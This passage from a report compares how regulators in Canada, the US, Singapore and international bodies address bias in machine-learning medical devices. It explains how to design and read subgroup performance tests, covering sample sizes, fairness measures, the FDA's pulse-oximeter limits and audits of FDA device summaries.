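Health Canada, the federal regulator, published its final premarket guidance on machine learning devices on 5 February 2025, a month after the FDA issued its draft. The Canadian guidance applies to devices in classes II to IV, which need a licence. It is not binding, as RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out, but the underlying regulations require devices to be safe and effective, and Health Canada can refuse a licence if the evidence is too weak.

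Health Canada encourages manufacturers to use Sex and Gender-Based Analysis Plus, a method for working out how a product or policy may affect different people. "Sex" refers to biology, "gender" to social roles and identity, and "Plus" to other factors such as age, ethnicity and disability. Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) links the method to the biological, economic and social differences in health discussed in Health Canada's guidance. A company might find that its heart attack model was trained on data from equal numbers of men and women, then use the analysis to check whether doctors had recorded women's symptoms less fully.

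Health Canada also expects the data to represent the Canadian population and clinical practice, and mentions skin pigmentation and biological differences between the sexes as examples. According to BLG (2025), it includes bias among the risks manufacturers should analyse, alongside false results, automation bias and declining performance.

McCarthy Tétrault's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says companies can expect to prepare similar information for both regulators, but the two documents differ on subgroups. The FDA's draft gives more detail on the test itself, including when a subgroup needs enough patients for statistical power and how to report confidence intervals. Health Canada takes a broader view of who might be at a disadvantage, since the FDA's list of demographic subgroups includes sex but not gender or economic circumstances. Both documents are worded as encouragement, and neither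 sets a minimum performance for any group. A company applying in both countries would do well to choose its subgroups using Health Canada's method and plan its statistics from the FDA's draft.

### Singapore's file on the data

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) addresses bias by asking companies to describe their data. In its *Regulatory Guidelines for Software Medical Devices*, HSA asks a company registering an AI device to give the source and size of its training, validation and test datasets and say how it labelled them. The company should also explain why the data are appropriate and adequate, and identify factors, such as bias, that could influence the results.

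As with Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, a company could describe its dataset well without calculating results for each group.

### International texts

Regulators in all these places take part in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which tries to bring national rules closer together. In January 2025 the forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice, building on a set that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA had issued in 2021. The IMDRF principles call for clinical evaluation with datasets that represent the intended patients, test data independent of the training data, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. They are short, and companies could claim to follow them with very different amounts of evidence.

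The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses governments more than companies. In *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), it suggests that regulation can make developers report characteristics such as the gender, race and ethnicity of the people in their training data. This advice is most useful to countries writing their first rules for AI devices.

STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, gives the most practical advice on datasets. Its 29 recommendations, published in 2024, are for people who compile health datasets and people who use them. Compilers should record who is in the data, who is missing and why. Developers should decide in advance which groups could be at risk of harm from a particular tool, compare its performance across them and report any differences or uncertainty. Choosing the groups for each tool avoids a weakness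 of fixed lists, which may include race but leave out, for example, patients who need an interpreter.

None of these bodies can refuse a licence, inspect a company or fine it. Their texts have practical effect only when someone with power over the company adopts them. Health Canada, for example, expects an application to describe how the manufacturer has taken good machine learning practice into account, as Fasken notes. A hospital could similarly write the STANDING Together recommendations into a purchase contract, and a company that then withheld its subgroup results would breach it.

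### The rules side by side

In the table, a threshold means a minimum level of performance that a tool must reach in each group.

| Rule or text | Binding or advisory | Groups named | Threshold for each group | Are subgroup results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA draft on AI devices | Advisory, and still a draft | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment | None | Yes, if the company follows the advice on public summaries |
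| US: special controls for ejection-fraction software | Binding | "Important cohorts", with clinical and technical examples | None | Depends on the published summary |
| EU: MDR | Binding | The manufacturer specifies the intended patients | None | Usually not |
| EU: AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Binding | Under-18s and vulnerable groups for risk; the provider chooses groups for accuracy | None | In the instructions for use "when appropriate" |
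| Great Britain: device regulations | Binding | None expressly | None | Usually not |
| England: DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Health bodies must have regard to them | None expressly | None | No, but a hospital can request the manufacturer's safety documents |
| Great Britain: equality duty | Binding on public bodies, not on manufacturers | Nine protected characteristics | None | No general duty to publish test results |
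| Canada: machine learning guidance | Advisory | Sex, gender and other identity factors | None | No general duty to publish them |
| Singapore: HSA software guidelines | Advisory | The company identifies possible sources of bias | None | No general duty to publish them |
| IMDRF principles | Advisory | The intended patient population | None | Advises giving users clear information |
| WHO regulatory considerations | Advisory | Gender, race and ethnicity, among others | None | Encourages transparency |
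| STANDING Together | Advisory | The developer chooses those at risk for each tool | None | Recommends reporting them |

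## Designing a subgroup test

Because these rules set no pass mark for each group, the value of a subgroup result depends on how well the manufacturer, or a hospital checking a tool on its own patients, designs the test. The tester has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. which groups of patients to compare;
2. which outcome to score the tool against;
3. which measure of performance to compare;
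4. how many patients each group needs;
5. which result counts as a pass.

A company should write and date its plan for a subgroup test before seeing any results. If it compares ten groups on three measures at two alert thresholds, it has 60 results to choose from, and some will probably make the tool look fair by chance. A reviewer can use the dated plan to check whether the company reported what it set out to report. The plan should fix the alert threshold and explain how to count scans that the tool rejects. The company can still look for other patterns afterwards, as long as it calls them exploratory and confirms them in new patients.

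### Choosing the groups

A test plan should include any group for which the tool could plausibly perform worse. But developers cannot foresee every weakness, because AI models do not necessarily learn the same biases as people. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* and recommend publishing demographic data even when nobody expects a difference. A sensible plan includes sex, age and ethnicity by default and adds the groups that matter for the particular tool.

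Sex and age are the easiest variables to include because almost every medical record has them. Age bands should depend on the disease. For a mammography tool, a split around the menopause makes sense because younger women tend to have denser breasts, in which tumours are harder to see. A single band for everyone over 65 could hide poor results in patients over 85.

Skin tone and ethnicity affect tools differently, though testers often use ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone. Skin tone matters to a device that shines light through the skin or analyses a photograph of it. Ethnicity matters more to a tool that learns from records of past care, because some groups have had less care than others. Two people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones, so the tester of an optical tool should measure skin tone directly. Skin tone cannot replace ethnicity either. FDA's draft guidance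 *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) states that the skin-tone scale the agency recommends is not a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity.

A developer cannot avoid the problem by leaving ethnicity out of the model's inputs. Walston and colleagues cite research in which AI recognised patients' race from medical images, and warn that a model may use such characteristics as a shortcut.

Language matters for tools that analyse speech, questionnaires or doctors' notes. A patient who speaks through an interpreter may have a shorter history in the notes, which leaves the tool with less information.

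Differences between hospitals or scanners can look like differences between patient groups. Suppose a tool misses more strokes in Black patients, but most Black patients in the test went to one hospital with an old scanner. The tester should compare Black and white patients scanned on the same model of scanner. If the gap disappears, the scanner is the likely cause, and more training images from old scanners may help. The tester should still report the original gap, because Black patients in that area get worse results whatever the cause.

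Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a performance gap that appears only when characteristics are combined. Suppose 400 patients have a disease, with 100 in each combination of two sexes and two ethnic groups. The tool finds the disease in 95 men and 85 women in the first ethnic group, and in 85 men and 95 women in the second. Sensitivity is 90% for each sex and each ethnic group. But the tool misses 15% of cases among women in the first ethnic group and men in the second, three times the rate in the other two subgroups.

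Few tests are large enough to examine many combinations. If half of 1,000 patients with a disease are women, a tenth are Black and a fifth are over 75, only about ten are likely to be Black women over 75. The plan should name the two or three combinations with the strongest clinical reason for concern. For the rest, the tester can publish the numbers without drawing conclusions.

### When the records lack the characteristic

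If the records do not include ethnicity or skin tone, the best solution is to ask patients their ethnicity or measure their skin tone. Patients are entitled to decline, and some will. The tester should report them as a separate "unknown" group, since leaving them out could make the results look better than they are.

When a test uses stored scans, it may be too late to ask patients about a characteristic that wasn't recorded. Walston and colleagues suggest also running the tool on a benchmark dataset that records the characteristic and has enough patients in each group. A performance gap between groups in the benchmark is a good reason to investigate, but finding no gap is weaker evidence that the tool works equally well for each group, because the benchmark patients may differ from those the tool is for.

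Some researchers guess ethnicity from names or postcodes, which tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another group of the same size, and the guess is wrong for a fifth of the patients in each. The measured sensitivities are then about 88% and 82%, so a ten-point gap looks like a six-point one.

### Choosing the outcome

A subgroup test can include the right groups and enough patients but still miss a serious bias if it scores the tool against the wrong outcome. The classic case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex health needs for extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

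The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the programme automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, while those from the 55th to the 96th could join if their doctor agreed. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score predicted cost similarly for both groups. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to treatment.

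Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. By one measure, the new target reduced the bias by 86%.

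This algorithm would have passed a subgroup test that used cost as the outcome, however many patients the test included. The tester should therefore check whether equally ill patients in every group are equally likely to have the outcome recorded. Hospital admissions, prescriptions and diagnosis codes all depend partly on who gets care. Laboratory results, biopsies and deaths are usually better, but they can mislead too. If doctors take biopsies mainly from patients the tool flagged, the cancers it missed may never be recorded, and its sensitivity will look too high. One remedy is to follow up a random sample of unflagged patients in each group.

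A measuring instrument can also bias the reference standard. Sleep clinics often use a pulse oximeter to help grade the severity of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study by the Boston health system Mass General Brigham that compared oxygen-based scoring with breathing events identified from airflow. Oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white participants. An AI tool that reproduced the oxygen-based score perfectly would appear equally accurate in both groups while underestimating the illness in Black patients.

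### Choosing the measure

Once the outcome is sound, the tester has to decide which performance measure should be equal across groups. In the earlier example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity had a positive predictive value of 50% in group A, where 10% of patients had the disease, but only about 16% in group B, where 2% did.

Judged by error rates, this tool treats the two groups equally. Judged by predictive value, it does not.

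To raise the predictive value in group B to 50% without losing sensitivity, the developer would have to cut the false alarms per 1,000 patients from 98 to 18. That means a specificity of 98.2% in group B and 90% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal. The general relationship, where p is the share of the group with the disease and PPV is the positive predictive value, is:

false positive rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

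If two groups have the same sensitivity and predictive value but different disease rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never raises a false alarm. Better engineering reduces the conflict between these measures but cannot remove it from an imperfect tool, so the tester has to choose a measure that suits how the tool will be used.

Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of fairness, and not all of them suit medicine. Kusner and Loftus explain some of them in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Under demographic parity, an algorithm makes positive predictions at the same rate in each group. The example tool flags 18% of group A and 11.6% of group B, so it fails. Equalizing the rates would mean missing more ill patients in group A or raising more false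 alarms in group B. Equality of opportunity, a more useful definition, requires the algorithm to give the beneficial prediction at the same rate to qualifying people in each group. For a diagnostic tool, this means equal sensitivity.

Screening tools examine large numbers of mostly healthy people, so the tester should compare sensitivity and specificity across subgroups. A missed cancer delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Predictive value is also worth reporting because it shows how many people will need follow-up for each case found, but it may differ between groups only because the disease is more common in one of them.

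For triage, the most important measure is sensitivity for urgent cases at the threshold the hospital uses. A patient whose brain bleed the tool misses may wait behind less urgent cases. If possible, the tester should also compare how long urgent patients in each group wait for a doctor to read their scans, since the tool is meant to shorten that wait. Predictive value matters too, because staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the tool.

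For risk prediction, the tester should compare calibration between groups. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a heart attack for patients in two groups, but 15% of those in the second group go on to have one. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 12%, the patients in the second group will miss out on treatment even though their actual risk is above the threshold. Comparing the AUC for each group may not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients within the group. Even a well-calibrated model will usually have different sensitivities at a single treatment threshold if the groups have different risks, so the tester should not expect both calibration and sensitivity to be equal across groups.

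Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor metric for almost any tool. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* describes a research model that predicted which patients would not respond to a drug. Among 22 patients under 16, the model predicted that everyone would respond, so its accuracy was 91% even though it missed both patients who did not. Its AUC in this group was a perfect 1, because it gave those two patients the highest risk scores, but neither score crossed the threshold for predicting non-response.

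### What an overall figure can hide

Most published studies of radiology AI don't report results by subgroup, but a reader can still calculate the worst result a group could have.

Let S be the overall sensitivity and x the group's share of the patients with the disease. The tool misses a share 1 − S of all those patients. In the worst case, every missed patient belongs to the same group, so the group's miss rate is (1 − S)/x. Its lowest possible sensitivity is therefore:

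1 − (1 − S)/x

If the tool misses more patients than the group contains, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

Walston and colleagues applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial tool that analyses chest X-rays. They collected 64 sensitivity figures from 27 studies. The average sensitivity was 84%, and on average 47% of the patients were women. At those averages, a test on 1,000 diseased patients would include 470 women, and the tool would miss 160 patients. If all 160 were women, the tool would find only 310 of the 470 women, a sensitivity of 66%.

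For this calculation, Walston and colleagues assumed that women were 47% of the patients with the disease, the same as their share of everyone tested. That gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. If women were 35% of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity would be 54%.

The true gap is almost certainly much smaller, because sensitivity in women would be 66% only if the tool never missed a man with the disease. But the formula shows that an overall figure guarantees little for small groups. In the datasets that Walston and colleagues reviewed, Asian patients typically made up 14% of those tested. If they also make up 14% of the patients with the disease, a tool could miss every one of them who has it and still reach an overall sensitivity of 86%. To guarantee a sensitivity of 80% in a group with a tenth of the cases, the tool would need an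 overall sensitivity of 98%. The same formula works for specificity if x is the group's share of the patients without the disease.

### How many patients each group needs

The tester can work out the number of patients from the precision required. For a sensitivity S and a margin of error d, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

number of patients with the disease = 1.96² × S × (1 − S)/d²

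With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of error of five percentage points, the tester needs 139 patients with the disease in each group. If a tenth of patients have the disease, that means testing about 1,400 patients per group. The table shows how quickly these numbers rise for greater precision or a rarer disease.

| Margin of error around 90% | Diseased patients per group | All patients per group, 10% with the disease | All patients per group, 2% with the disease |
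|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 6,950 |
| 3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 19,250 |
| 2 points | 865 | 8,650 | 43,250 |

Walston and colleagues also arrive at 139 in an example about software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They estimate that a study comparing men and women would need about 2,800 patients if 10% of patients have the disease. The study they based the example on had 1,232. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 were probably too small to compare the sexes, even though sex splits patients into two large groups.

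The Crohn's disease model was 100% accurate in patients aged 40 and over, but there were only four of them. A 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 40% to 100%, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusion about fairness.

A company can reduce the total number of patients it needs by adding extra cases of the disease to its test set. This works for measuring sensitivity, as long as the company doesn't choose only obvious cases. But the share of patients with the disease will be artificially high, so the company can't measure predictive value or calibration directly from the results.

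The number of patients used to develop a model also affects how precise its predictions are. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* recommends checking this precision for different groups at the planning stage. In its breast cancer example, with 920 participants, the expected average error in predicted risk was 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women, who made up only 26% of the dataset, and 2.7 for postmenopausal women.

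### Testing whether a gap exists

Showing that two groups differ in sensitivity is harder than estimating each group's sensitivity, because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 199 diseased patients in each group. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% takes about 686 in each group.

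If the minority group is hard to recruit, a larger majority group can partly compensate. But even if the tester knew that the majority's sensitivity was exactly 90%, the test would need about 86 diseased patients from the minority to detect a sensitivity of 80% in that group.

A small test can miss a large difference between groups, so a non-significant result does not show that a tool works equally well in both, although companies sometimes report it as if it did. Suppose a test includes 50 diseased patients from each of two groups, and the tool detects the disease in 45 of one group and 40 of the other. The ten-point difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favour of the second group to 24 points in favour of the first, so the result is compatible with a large gap. A test of this size would detect a true difference between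 90% and 80% less than a third of the time. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a company could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer patients.

A non-inferiority margin solves this problem. The tester decides in advance on the largest gap it will accept, say five points, and the tool passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that margin. A small test therefore makes it harder to pass, because it produces a wide interval. In the example with 50 patients per group, the tool fails because the gap could be as large as 24 points.

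This stricter standard needs more patients. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, the tester needs about 142 patients with the disease per group for a ten-point margin and 566 for a five-point margin, again with 80% power. If the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 88% in the other, a five-point margin requires about 1,700 per group. These numbers help explain why the FDA's AI draft recommends adequate power only for subgroups about which the manufacturer makes a claim.

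The margin for the difference in sensitivity between groups should depend on what a missed case means for the patient. With a five-point margin, a tool could pass while missing up to 50 more cancers per 1,000 in one group than in the other. That might be tolerable if a radiologist also reads every scan, but not if the tool works alone. The company should justify the margin to clinicians and patients before the test, since it could otherwise choose one wide enough for its tool to pass. The test also needs a minimum sensitivity for each group, because a tool that works equally badly for every group would otherwise pass.

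Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, there is still a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. In non-inferiority testing, more comparisons make it more likely that a good tool will fail. A tool that must pass five independent comparisons, each with 80% power, has only a 33% chance of passing them all, even if it works equally well in every group. The tester can recruit more patients, or apply the pass mark only to a few important groups and report the others with confidence intervals.

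### A pass mark for pulse oximeters

The FDA has proposed numerical limits on performance differences for pulse oximeters. Under its 2013 guidance, a company could test a device on ten healthy adults, provided that at least two participants or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, had dark skin. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the agency recommends at least 150 participants.

In the recommended laboratory study, researchers lower the oxygen in healthy volunteers' blood and compare the oximeter's readings with measurements from arterial blood. They collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings, at true oxygen levels from 70% to 100%.

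The FDA recommends two ways of recording skin tone. For the Monk scale, a researcher compares the volunteer's forehead with ten printed shades. At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall into each of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The individual typology angle (ITA) is a more objective measure, which researchers calculate from an instrument's reading of skin colour. Darker skin has a lower ITA. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest Monk group should have an ITA of −50° or below. Men and women should each make up at least 40% of every Monk group.

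To pass, the oximeter must meet three criteria:

- Its overall error, calculated as a root mean square, is below 3%. This calculation gives extra weight to large errors.
- The average error differs by less than 3.5 points between any two Monk groups when true oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
- The average error differs by less than the same limits across a 100-point change in ITA at the place where the sensor touches the skin.

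The company must show each result with 95% confidence, so the second and third criteria work like non-inferiority margins. Suppose that, at oxygen levels above 85%, an oximeter reads one point too high in the lightest group and two points too high in the darkest, a difference of one point. The device meets the limit for that comparison if the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 1.4, but fails if it runs from 0.4 to 1.6.

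The analysis must include everyone who enrolled, and the company has to report how many readings were missing or invalid. These requirements stop the company from dropping volunteers on whom the device worked badly.

The separate limits on differences matter because a low overall error can hide a gap between groups. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, well below the 3% limit. If a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin, the error in that group could in theory be as high as 3.2%. As with the lowest-sensitivity formula, this would require perfect readings for everyone else, so it is very unlikely, but only a separate comparison can rule out a smaller gap.

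The FDA still lists the oximeter guidance as a draft, and finalising it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor reports. Its limits would not be binding even once finalised.

In a *JAMA* article reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement but raise several objections. They warn that only one or two manufacturers could soon run studies of 150 people, which might shrink the market and raise prices. They would rather let companies justify a smaller study when their device's readings vary little. The FDA already allows the number to change as data accumulate, but the draft gives no minimum for a smaller study.

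They also doubt that the laboratory results will hold for patients. Manufacturers often warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and the signal, and some data suggest that this could mask differences by skin tone. The FDA recommends reporting signal strength but does not rule out warming. Researchers also assign volunteers to the three groups by judging their skin tone by eye. Because the ITA requirement covers only half of the darkest group, as few as 12.5% of the volunteers might have objectively dark skin. The limits of 3.5 and 1.5 points rest largely on assumptions and preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

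### Whether AI devices could have such limits

The oximeter is unusually easy to test against a numerical limit. It measures one quantity, the blood test provides a firm reference standard, and researchers can safely lower oxygen levels in volunteers. A company testing a lung cancer tool has to find patients who already have the disease, in every group, and doctors may disagree about some of the diagnoses. Testing against a five-point margin would require 566 diseased patients per group, while the FDA's example of an AI submission implied only 65 American Indian and Alaska Native patients with the disease.

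No single threshold for differences between groups would suit all AI devices. Kusner and Loftus describe a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, that each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the FDA applied this rule to sensitivity, a tool that found 90% of cancers in one group and 72% in another would pass, although it missed cancers nearly three times as often in the second group.

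A limit on the gap alone could also favour the worse tool. Suppose one tool finds 95% of cancers in men and 88% in women, and another finds 85% and 82%. Under a five-point limit, only the second could pass, even though the first is better for both sexes. A manufacturer could also meet the limit by making its tool less sensitive in the group where it works best. Some gaps come from the disease itself. If tumours are harder to see in dense breasts, radiologists miss more of them too, and a tool with unequal sensitivity might still reduce the existing inequality.

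These objections are good reasons not to set one limit for every device, but they do not rule out limits for particular types. The FDA could write them into the special controls for a type of device, as it already does with other testing requirements. It could start where the disease is common, the reference standard is firm and the groups are large, for example by comparing results for men and women in software that reads electrocardiograms. The tool would have to reach a minimum sensitivity in each group. If the gap between groups exceeded the margin, the company would have to show that the tool still improves on current care for the group with worse results. For small groups, the FDA could ask for an estimate with its confidence interval at authorisation and data from more cases after the device goes on sale.

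## Checking what the public record says about an authorised device

A hospital considering buying an AI device can search the public record for results broken down by patient group. This is easiest for devices sold in the United States, because the FDA publishes more about each device than European authorities do. Even there, most companies' public documents don't include these results.

### Where to look

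A buyer can start with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which is searchable online and downloadable as a spreadsheet. Each entry has a submission number that links to the device's record in the FDA's database. The list can be some months out of date. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of website updates, shows one new version on 16 June and the next on 4 September. If a product isn't on the list, the buyer should search the 510(k) database by product and company name before concluding that the FDA never cleared it.

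The database record shows when the FDA received the submission, when it decided and whether it authorised a predetermined change control plan. It also shows whether the company chose to file a summary or a statement, which affects what a hospital can find out.

A 510(k) summary is a public document, usually a few pages long, written by the company. Under eCFR's *§ 807.92 Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, it must be detailed enough for a reader to understand the basis for the FDA's decision. A company can instead file a statement certifying, in the wording of FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement*, that it will provide all its safety and effectiveness information within 30 days to anyone who asks. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, describes this information as a copy of the submission without patient identifiers, trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A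 hospital that sends a request may therefore learn more from a company that filed a statement than from one that filed a summary.

FDA staff write their own decision summary for some devices. One example is ArteraAI Breast, software that estimates the outlook for breast cancer patients from images of their tissue. Artera filed a statement for it, and the FDA posted its own summary when it cleared the product in May 2026.

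Two other FDA databases cover problems after authorisation. One lists recalls, and the other, MAUDE, holds reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checked both for 691 AI devices. They found 489 event reports about 36 devices and 113 recalls of 40 devices. Three quarters of the recalls were for software problems, such as flipped images or another patient's scan appearing in a comparison. One company recalled a product because its low sensitivity was delaying diagnosis. A buyer should check both databases for such faults, but finding none is weak evidence that a device is unbiased, because event reports seldom reveal bias.

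In Europe, a hospital can look up a product's registration in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, but it will rarely find test results there. The MDR requires manufacturers to publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, and most AI software is in a lower class.

The remaining source is medical journals. PubMed covers most of them, and the Health AI Register links CE-marked radiology products to published studies. Walston and colleagues, who used both, struggled to find relevant studies because the standard indexing terms don't identify particular products or manufacturers. Some studies also predate the product's name, so searching for the company as well can help find them.

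### Reading one summary

Saige-Dx, made by DeepHealth, marks possible cancers on three-dimensional mammograms and rates how suspicious each one looks, while a radiologist reads the same images. The FDA cleared a new version on 15 June 2026, with the previous version as the predicate. The new version also works with Siemens machines and can compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier one.

DeepHealth tested each change by running the software on stored mammograms, without radiologists. The Siemens test had 2,425 mammograms, 509 of them from Siemens machines. The other test had 684 patients with an earlier mammogram on file. The table compares what a buyer would want to know with what DeepHealth reports in its summary.

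| Question | What DeepHealth reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the tests? | Race, ethnicity, breast density and scanner brand; average, lowest and highest age | The number of women in each age band |
| How many had cancer? | Nothing | The number overall and in each group |
| How accurate was the software? | Both tests met criteria set in advance | The criteria, AUC, sensitivity and specificity |
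| Did accuracy differ between groups? | "Similar standalone performance trends" by density, age, race, ethnicity, scanner and type of lesion | Every figure for every group |
| Where did the data come from? | The test data were separate from the development data | The hospitals, and the make-up of the training data |

DeepHealth describes its patients better than most companies do. Black women made up 31% of the Siemens test (751 mammograms), and the company reports that it did not know the race of another 19%. But without the number of cancers, a reader can't work out how precise any result for Black women would be. The test of earlier mammograms included only 74 Black women. If half of them had cancer and the software found 90% of those cancers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

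The word "similar" means very little for the smallest groups. The Siemens test included eight American Indian or Alaska Native women and four Pacific Islanders. Even if all eight had cancer and the software found every case, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would start at about 63%.

The main criterion in the Siemens test was also a weak check on Siemens machines. DeepHealth had to show that the AUC for the whole dataset was not meaningfully worse with the Siemens mammograms than without them. Since they were only 21% of the total, a poor result on them would be diluted. To illustrate with sensitivity, if the software found 90% of cancers on other machines and 80% on Siemens machines, and cancer was equally common in both groups, adding the Siemens cases would lower the overall figure only to about 88%. DeepHealth did compare manufacturers separately, but this was a secondary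 analysis and its figures were not published.

The documents for earlier versions don't fill these gaps. Innolitics, a consultancy that extracts data from FDA clearance documents, found the same phrase about similar trends in one of these earlier documents, but no performance figures. Its extract for version 3.1.0 has no figures either.

A hospital therefore can't tell from the summary how well Saige-Dx works for its own patients, though none of this suggests that the software works badly for anyone.

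Other companies' records can be more detailed. Clairity's Allix5 uses mammograms to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years, and the FDA granted its De Novo request in May 2025. According to Innolitics, the study's goal for Black patients was an AUC whose confidence interval started at 0.64 or higher. The software met that goal, with an AUC of 0.67 (interval 0.65 to 0.69). In women with breast implants the AUC was higher, at 0.73, but the interval ran from 0.59 to 0.87, and Innolitics lists the goal for this group as not demonstrated. A clinic that treats many women with implants can see from this that it needs more evidence.

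### How often companies report results by group

The Saige-Dx summary is more informative than most. For an audit in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lin and colleagues read the decision summaries of all 691 AI devices on the FDA's list that the agency authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. They recorded the study design, the number of patients and sites, the patients' demographics, the measures of accuracy and any safety assessment. They also recorded whether the company had assessed bias by reporting performance separately for different groups.

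| Information in the summary | Share of 691 devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Number of sites | 18.4% |
| Any assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Patients' demographics | 4.5% |
| Assessment by race or ethnicity | 2.5% |

Sixty devices were assessed for bias in some way, most often by sex (49) or age (37). Only one was assessed by skin tone. Just 31 summaries described the patients' demographics, so for at least 29 devices, the company must have reported a comparison between groups without describing who was in the study.

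Many of the tests were too small to show much about how well the devices work for minorities. Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If half of those patients had the disease, a group that made up a tenth of the sample would contribute about 15 cases.

Journals contain more detail, but they cover few products well. Walston and colleagues searched for studies that tested commercial radiology AI on patients and found 545, covering 252 products. Their researchers reported the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity in 392 of these studies, but reported both the numbers and the tool's performance for at least one of those characteristics in only 77. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, so a buyer of any of the other 200 would have found none.

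Studies most often compared results by sex. Only eight had both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity. Of the 67 studies with results by age, 27 did not include the number of patients in each age group, so readers could not judge how precise those results were. Buyers are more likely to find results for at least one demographic group in studies on chest X-rays (30%) than in those on CT (10%) or MRI (8%).

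Japanese hospitals have even less information. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of the 20 AI radiology products that Japan's device regulator had approved by the end of 2024. An insert is the official product information and usually the first document a clinician consults. None of the 20 contained results by age, sex or ethnicity, and 16 gave the number of cases but no demographic breakdown. One company had tested its product on 30 cases.

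Three of the Japanese inserts broke results down by make of scanner, which can reveal differences in performance. One tool for finding lung nodules raised an average of 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.0 on GE scanners. The same insert shows that the test cases came from the United States, which is useful information for a hospital in Osaka.

### Whether reporting has improved

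FDA summaries seem to have improved, though most for newer devices still include no assessment of bias. In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices and closer monitoring of bias. Lin and colleagues found an assessment of bias for 2.5% of the devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of those authorised from 2021 onwards.

The 19.3% probably overstates how many summaries contain figures a hospital could use because, as Lin and colleagues note, companies that evaluated bias or safety typically did not disclose the results. Other kinds of reporting got worse, with the share of summaries that included safety assessment results falling from 36.8% to 13.4%. The audit also ends in July 2023. The list has more than doubled since then, and the FDA issued its draft guidance on AI devices well after that date.

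Walston and colleagues found no clear increase in the share of journal studies that include subgroup results. They estimated that the odds of a study including them rose by about 4% a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. A 13% annual rise would more than triple the odds in ten years, so they could have missed a real improvement.

The same caution applies to their finding on manufacturer sponsorship. Sponsored studies were about as likely as others to include subgroup results, with an odds ratio of 1.01. But only 78 studies were sponsored, and the interval of 0.49 to 1.92 is consistent with anything from about half the odds to nearly double. Walston and colleagues also acknowledge that having one author design and carry out the review may have affected which studies it included.

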